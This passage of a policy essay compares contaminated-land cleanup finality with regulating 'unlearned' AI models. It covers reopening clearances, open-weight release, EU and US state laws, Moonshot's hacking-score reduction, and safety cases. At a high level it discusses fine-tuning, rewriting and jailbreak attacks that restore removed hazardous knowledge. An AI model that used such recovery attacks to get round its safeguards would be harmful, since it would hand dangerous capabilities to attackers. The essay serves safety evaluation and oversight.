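The argument for the NRC's approach is that people won't invest in land if they might have to pay to clean it up again. In 1991, a federal appeals court observed that uncertain liability "seriously frustrates corporate planning and needed bank financing". Owners have less reason to start a cleanup they can never finish, and buyers may prefer to build on uncontaminated land elsewhere. Goldberg Segalla's *Reopener Alert*, a law firm's warning to its clients, describes companies that settled but still face the risk of new claims, which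 grows as scientists identify more chemicals of concern.

In 1999, a House committee also complained that EPA's involvement at sites the NRC was already regulating had raised doubts about whether the NRC's decisions were final. The agencies responded in 2002 with *Consultation and Finality on Decommissioning and Decontamination of Contaminated Sites*. Under this agreement, EPA generally leaves such sites to the NRC, and the NRC consults EPA in harder cases, such as when groundwater exceeds drinking water limits or the owner wants a restricted release. *Memorandum of Understanding Between EPA and NRC*, a presentation by an NRC official, lists a loss of public confidence among the drawbacks of having two regulators (Greeves 2002). The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an advocacy group, objected that the agreement leaves radioactivity in the ground after the owner has escaped all liability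 (NIRS).

Both sides have a point, but the NRC's rule depends on getting the first decision right. The agency usually does its own survey to confirm the owner's results before it ends a license, which makes a narrow right to reopen easier to defend. Companies have also settled under Superfund without full finality, but most would have been liable anyway, so their willingness to settle isn't evidence of what someone with a free choice would accept.

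### What should reopen a cleared model

Suppose a regulator has cleared an unlearned model because recovering the hazardous knowledge would cost more than a set amount. Several later events could undermine that decision. The table shows how the two approaches would probably treat them.

| Event | Superfund approach | NRC approach |
|---|---|---|
| A new attack on the model costs less than the limit | Reopen | Reopen if the threat is significant |
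| Someone publishes data that attackers previously had to collect | Reopen | Probably leave closed, because the model met the criteria when cleared |
| Computing becomes cheaper, as everyone expected | Unclear, because the change was foreseeable | Leave closed |
| A study shows that the permitted level of knowledge is dangerous | Reopen | Leave closed |
| A better unlearning method appears, but the model still meets its limit | Leave closed | Leave closed |
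| The developer is found to have falsified its results | Reopen if the model is unsafe | Reopen if the threat is significant |

The Superfund approach suits models better because most of these events are likely within a few years. Rosati and colleagues' rewriting attack, for instance, appeared a year after O'Brien's filtered models. The more useful question is whether the model is safe now, but a regulator following the NRC's approach would have to ask whether the original tests had been wrong.

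Untested uses should also be grounds for reopening a clearance decision, just as vapor from contaminated groundwater was grounds for revisiting the cleanup plan in Mountain View. If people run a cleared model in a new compressed format or connect it to a search tool, the original test result may no longer apply.

The regulator should record what it knew when it cleared the model, including the attacks testers tried, their budgets, the datasets they assumed an attacker could get, and the price of computing. Without this record, a developer could argue that any later attack was a variation on something the regulator had already considered. The record would also give the developer, like a company under a Superfund decree, an incentive to disclose weaknesses before clearance, because a disclosed weakness could not be used against it later as new information.

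Cheaper computing needs separate treatment because it isn't a surprise. Let C₀ be the cost of the cheapest known attack at clearance and B the budget of the attackers the regulator has in mind. If the cost of a given attack halves every h years, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

and it falls to B when

t = h × log₂(C₀ / B)

Suppose that at clearance the attack costs ten times the budget, and that the cost halves every two years. The cost will fall to the budget after 3.32 halvings, or about 6.6 years. If someone finds an attack that is five times cheaper soon after clearance, the margin shrinks to a factor of two and lasts only about two years. A review every five years could easily come too late. It would make more sense to give the clearance an expiry date based on the remaining margin, and to recalculate it whenever someone publishes a better attack.

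Frequent reviews are much more practical for models than for land. A regulator could keep a secure copy of the cleared model and test a new attack on it within days, without visiting the developer. Testing would also continue if the developer went out of business or lost interest.

The decision to reopen a clearance is hardest to judge fairly when the threshold has been revised. EPA's distinction between new evidence and a new analysis of old evidence is a reasonable starting point. The regulator should be able to reopen every clearance that relied on the permitted level if a trial with volunteers shows that models at that level give novices real help. A new administration that merely prefers a stricter number should apply it only to future models.

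Finality matters here as well, particularly to people who build on someone else's model. A hospital may spend a year adapting and testing a model and then learn that the regulator has withdrawn the model's clearance. The regulator could use two thresholds, requiring the developer to act whenever the model no longer met the regulator's standard, but requiring existing users to stop only when the threat was significant. Otherwise, those users would be harmed by a mistake they had no way to detect.

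### When the weights are already public

Reopening a decision about a hosted model is useful because the company can restrict or withdraw the model within hours. Doing so prevents further harm unless someone has stolen the weights.

If the model is open-weight, the regulator can still deal with the developer, but neither can recall the copies people have downloaded. The developer can delete the official download and warn users, and websites that host the model can remove it and its modified versions. Law-abiding companies will probably stop using it, but someone planning an attack can keep a copy on a private computer.

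This differs from Superfund more than it may seem. EPA's promise not to sue, even when final, protects only the company. Because the land is still there, EPA can clean it with public money if a remedy fails, but nobody can do the equivalent for a model at any price.

A public warning that a particular model's safeguards can be undone can also help attackers choose which model to download, whereas a warning about contaminated soil keeps people away from it. If the attack isn't yet public, the regulator may have to contact hosting sites and large users privately and delay publishing the details.

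Removing the official copies still helps, because people who first become interested in misusing the model a year later may not find it, or may find only a damaged or altered copy. The danger can also fade if other models or published papers come to offer the same help. But the regulator can't control how long the danger lasts in either case.

How strong the proof should be before release depends partly on how long a mistake would last. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator would take three months to discover and correct a mistaken clearance of a hosted model. The same mistake with an open-weight model would cause harm at the same rate for five years, and so do 20 times as much harm. If the regulator accepts a 5 percent chance of false clearance for the hosted model, it would have to reduce that chance to 0.25 percent for the open-weight model to keep the expected harm equal.

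Doubling the number of random samples can cut the chance of false clearance twentyfold. Showing that fewer than 1 percent of prompts produce hazardous answers takes 299 samples with no hazardous answers if the accepted chance of false clearance is 5 percent, and 597 if it is 0.25 percent. But more samples of the same kind can't protect against an attack that nobody has invented, so most of the extra evidence should come from a greater variety of attacks and a larger safety margin on the effort needed to recover the knowledge.

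Congress required EPA to grant a final clearance, giving up its right to reopen the decision, only where waste had been taken away, destroyed or permanently immobilized. EPA refused to count putting waste in containers. Releasing a model's weights is in practice a final clearance too. By the same logic, a method that only blocks access to the knowledge, as RMU mostly does, should not qualify a dangerous model for open release. A developer would need evidence that the knowledge was absent, for instance because the model never learned it, and that nobody could easily put it back.

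Supporters of open models can fairly reply that this rule may be impossible to meet for the most capable ones. Open weights have benefits, including for safety, since they let outsiders such as Qi's team test a model. A strict rule would also achieve little if equally dangerous models were already available. I think these are reasons to apply the rule only to models that would give attackers substantially more help than they can already get, though they don't make a weak block more durable.

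Staged release offers a compromise. The developer first runs the model as a hosted service, then gives the weights to a limited number of outside testers under contract, and publishes them only if the testers fail to restore the hazardous knowledge. Let q be the chance that the model has a serious flaw that earlier tests missed, and d the chance that the outside testers would find it. If they find nothing, the chance that the flaw is there falls to

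q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

With q at 10 percent and d at 60 percent, this is 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4 percent. The stage with outside testers is essential because ordinary customers of a hosted service can't try most attacks on the weights. But it adds some risk of theft, and the delay holds up legitimate users. A few months of testing would also have missed the attack by Rosati and colleagues, since staging mainly catches flaws that existing methods can find.

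A developer could cover part of what remains by paying into a trust like those that the NRC's rules provide for at restricted sites, which are assumed to earn 1 percent a year after inflation (eCFR). At that rate, a trust needs 100 times the annual cost to pay it forever, so $200,000 worth of monitoring and testing a year would take $20 million. At the 7 percent that EPA uses to discount private cleanup costs, the same work would appear to need less than $3 million.

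For an open-weight model, the fund could pay for repeated testing, for tracking misuse, and for defenses such as fixing software flaws that the model could exploit. Similarly, under EPA's 1987 guidance, a company that wanted EPA to give up its right to reopen a case could offer a "premium payment" to insure against future work. Such a payment suits an open release well because the developer makes it while it can still choose whether to release the model.

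It is hard to decide how much the developer should pay, because monitoring has a predictable cost but nobody can reliably price a small chance of a catastrophe. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company too little reason to be careful if the damage could far exceed what it can pay. For example, if a company worth $100 million releases a model that contributes to $10 billion of damage, it can pay for at most 1 percent. A large deposit would increase the incentive, but it would also exclude universities and small companies whose models may be safe. The deposit should depend on how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed.

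The regulator can also attach conditions to the developer's next model. Developers often reuse their data, code and unlearning methods, so a failure in one model is evidence against the others. After a new attack succeeds on a cleared model, the regulator could suspend clearances for unreleased models that relied on the same method and require the developer to show that the attack doesn't work on them. It could also require the developer to keep its next model on its own servers until outsiders have tested it. These conditions don't affect copies already in circulation, but they give the developer a reason to report a weakness before release, when it would only have to delay the release, instead of hoping that nobody finds the weakness until the following model is ready.

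## What AI laws and developers now ask for as proof

The European Union and California have laws on advanced AI models in force, but neither has a procedure for approving an unlearned model or a test it must pass before its developer can claim to have removed hazardous knowledge. Developers choose their own evidence and explain it to a regulator in the EU and mainly to the public in California.

### The European code of practice

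Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and to reduce any risks large enough to affect society as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Developers can sign the code or show that they comply by other means.

Measure 5.1 is the requirement most relevant to unlearning. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks as examples. The developer must also consider how it will release the model, so an open-weight model should need safeguards that survive retraining. The measure lists filtering the training data as a possible safeguard, but it doesn't list unlearning. It also doesn't define "sufficiently" by a number of training steps, an attacker's budget,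 or a limit on the score the model may regain.

Developers also decide how much risk is acceptable. They define tiers of measurable capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability and for safeguards that someone might get around.

Before putting a model on the market, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It includes all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the limitations of each safeguard. A developer relying on unlearning would have to explain how the method meets Measure 5.1, so an AI Office official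 could reasonably ask how much effort it would take to recover the removed knowledge.

After release, the developer must normally give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. For an unlearned model, that would presumably be the base model, which evaluators need in order to validate their tests. The developer usually can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

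If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must fix the problem before going on, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary. The Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act it can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm BCLP gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

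Following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still reject a removal claim from a developer that had done everything in it. This keeps the burden of proof on the developer, just as the owner of a contaminated site has to prove it is clean. But unlike the site owner, who knows the contamination limit before testing begins, a developer in Europe has to guess what the AI Office will accept.

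### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, and use outsiders to assess whether the safeguards work. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety.

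The law doesn't require evidence of removal, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. This rule would probably cover a claim to have removed knowledge of biological weapons. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. TAR's developers apparently reported honestly what they saw, so a company in their position would probably not have broken the law.

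Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The ban on misleading statements also covers smaller developers of frontier models, but the penalty clause names only the large ones.

A large developer can also face penalties for failing to follow its own framework. If a company promises to retrain every unlearned model ten times with a $10,000 budget, the attorney general can enforce that promise. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing", so the law gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

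SB 53 sets a baseline for marginal risk by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk any information that people can get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that another company's model gives it too. By contrast, the European code does compare models with each other in its rules on protecting model weights from theft. A developer is exempt from those rules if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, so a single careless release can reduce the duties of every developer with a weaker model.

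The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so help for a human hacker seems to fall outside it. The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes many specialized models. Training Maiwald's largest protein model took about 1/17,500 of that amount. If an outside team restored a model's hazardous knowledge for $50, the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident unless harm followed.

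Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles of AI governance and finds only partial or vague alignment. It questions whether a law based on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risks. I think the criticism is fair for removal claims, because a published score is of little use to readers who can't tell whether anyone tried to undo the removal. The law's protection for employees who report violations may do more against fraud, which former workers helped expose at Hunters Point.

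New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor can find out that a company skipped a promised test by comparing its records with its framework, but would have to attack the model to find out that an unlearning method doesn't work.

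### Moonshot's hacking score

The most detailed recent claim about removing a dangerous capability concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot says it removed hacking-related material from the model's training. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. The removal therefore applied to the added training, which began with a model that still had whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

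*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the announcement's section on cybersecurity. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

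To measure the effect, Moonshot used its own test of recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and succeeds if it can make the program run code of its choosing within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
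|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 percent |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5 percent |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 percent |

Few developers publish a comparison like the one between the two versions of K3.1 Pro, which isolates the effect of the removed material far better than a comparison with K3 would. The effect was small. The added training raised the score by 57.2 points without the removal and by 47.7 points with it, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the share of tasks that the model failed doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent.

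The strength of the evidence for even this depends on how many tasks the test included, which Maier doesn't say. With 100 tasks, two equally capable models would differ by 9.5 points or more about one time in twenty, but with 400 they almost never would.

The limit of three attempts also matters, because an attacker has no such limit. If every task were equally hard, a model that solved 81 percent within three attempts would solve about 43 percent on the first attempt and more than 99 percent within ten. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than that.

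Moonshot aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is a background-based standard, with the best existing AI models as the background. Moonshot doesn't claim that the model can't hack, but according to Maier, it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

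Outside tests of the Kimi models broadly agree. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, July 2026) reported an overall score of 32.2 percent for K3, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models. Both open and closed models have improved since then. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AI Security Institute, 2026) compares K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three simulated networks built for practicing attacks. The two performed about equally, and neither completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, roughly five months after the closed one. That is within the lag of four to seven months that the institute estimated in July, and the institute thinks this lag has broadly held.

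Moonshot therefore seems to have met its own standard, but I think it chose the wrong one. Two models with the same hacking ability don't pose the same risk if one is a monitored service and the other is a download. Moonshot has two better arguments. One is the comparison with DeepSeek's model, which an attacker could get on similar terms. The other is that open models help organizations find flaws in old software that nobody else is likely to examine.

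Maier's account doesn't mention any test of fine-tuning the finished model on the removed material, so we can't tell how much fine-tuning it would take to regain the missing 9.5 points. This matters less than usual here, because an attacker who downloads the model can already use it to solve 81 percent of the tasks.

Chinese developers may soon have a legal reason to claim that unlearning removed hazardous knowledge from their models. AsiaOne reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. If the rules cover general-purpose models, officials will have to decide how much hacking ability makes a model subject to them.

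### Biology models trained without viruses

Two developers of well-known biology models make a different claim, that they kept some viral data out of training. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for Evo 2, which models DNA. The company EvolutionaryScale excluded viral proteins from the data for ESM3-open, which models proteins. Both organizations published their model's weights.

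These developers can say that their models were never trained on the excluded sequences, which is a stronger starting point than Moonshot's. Outsiders can partly check this claim by testing how badly the models do on viruses. But the claim covers only the training data, and a regulator also needs to know what the model can still work out and how easily someone could add what it lacks. Maiwald's low recovery costs may not carry over to Evo 2 or ESM3-open, so each model needs its own results by virus family and its own recovery curve.

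SB 53 is unlikely to require them, because it applies only to models designed for general use.

### Tying a claim to its tests

A safety case is one proposed way to organize such evidence. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. For an unlearned open-weight model, the main claim might be that an attacker with $1,000 gets no more help from it than from public sources. That claim would depend on at least four smaller ones: the tests can detect the knowledge, skilled attackers failed to restore it within that budget, the baseline accurately reflects the help available from public sources, and the tested file is the one the developer released.

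The format makes claims without evidence easy to spot. It also shows how doubts accumulate. If each of the four smaller claims has an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81 percent. The European report to the AI Office already resembles a safety case, because developers must use it to justify releasing a model and to state when that justification would fail.

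Safety cases for hosted models often rely on monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes monitoring every running copy of a model as critical for checking that its developer is following a safety case. Nobody can monitor every running copy of an open-weight model, so its safety case must depend on the weights alone.

Xu and colleagues propose an "evidence profile", which is more specific to unlearning. It records results separately under six headings instead of combining them into one score. The table applies the headings to Moonshot's claim.

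| Heading | What it covers | Evidence in Maier's account |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | How much of the target remains | 81.0 percent of tasks solved, down from 90.5 |
| Specificity | Unintended changes to other knowledge | No comparison of the two versions |
| Utility | Whether useful abilities remain | High coding scores for the released version only |
| Robustness | Attempts to recover the target | No fine-tuning attack |
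| Persistence | Whether the removal lasts through updates and use | No later test |
| Completeness | Whether the removal reached every place it had to | Material removed from two stages of added training |

This evidence supports the claim that removing the material lowered the hacking score, but not the claims that the model had lost the ability or that nobody could restore it. Under Xu's scheme, a claim is unsupported if the relevant test is missing, so a developer gains nothing by skipping tests.

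The scheme also has a rule for passing. Let V be the remaining influence of the target, Q the model's performance on what it should keep, and D the unwanted change to everything else. The removal passes if

V(p, a, h) ≤ ε_p, Q(h) ≥ η and D(h) ≤ κ

for every path p by which the knowledge could come out, every attack condition a, and every time h at which someone tests. The limits ε_p, η and κ have to be fixed before anyone judges the results. Because every combination must pass, a good average can't hide one successful attack.

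Testing three paths (the model's parameters, a connected document store and a saved memory) against four kinds of attack on three dates takes 36 checks. If a clean model had a 5 percent chance of failing each check by bad luck, and the checks were independent, it would pass all 36 only 16 percent of the time, so each check would need a larger sample.

A more serious weakness is that the rule covers only the attacks the developer lists. A developer who lists ordinary questions and a few jailbreaks can pass with a model that anyone could retrain in ten minutes to restore the hazardous knowledge. The regulator, or a tester it appoints, should therefore write the list.

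### Whether a fixed standard is premature

Some researchers and officials doubt that anyone knows enough yet to set a numerical standard in law. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes the science of evaluations as in its early stages. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties of AI systems may be impossible to verify effectively, even if countries solve the problems of security and of proving which model they tested. They consider approval of a safety case a possible ideal for international agreements, but found it hard to discuss because AI safety was so poorly understood. They used the amount of training compute as a substitute.

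A threshold based on training compute doesn't help with unlearning because it treats a base model and its unlearned version alike. The two took almost the same amount of computing to train.

Samwald and colleagues likewise call finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge". Their code often requires the "state of the art" instead of a fixed technique, and recognizes alternatives that work at least as well. This allows the requirement to tighten without a new law. If a regulator had required models in 2025 to withstand O'Brien's attack of 10,000 steps, a model that passed might have failed a much shorter test using Rosati's rewriting attack, which appeared a year later. A fixed public test also gives developers a target to train against, as WMDP did.

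These are good reasons not to write a WMDP score or a number of training steps into a statute, but weaker reasons to have no standard, because somebody still has to decide whether each model is acceptable. The developer usually decides now, and Moonshot's choice of the frontier as its limit shows how much depends on that decision. The European code also endorses precaution where the scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, as is true of most removal claims.

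A regulator could set lasting rules for the parts of a test that are unlikely to become outdated, such as repeated runs, secret questions and attacks tuned to each model, and revise the budgets and limits more often. California already takes a similar approach to the definitions in SB 53. Its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change which models and developers the law covers.
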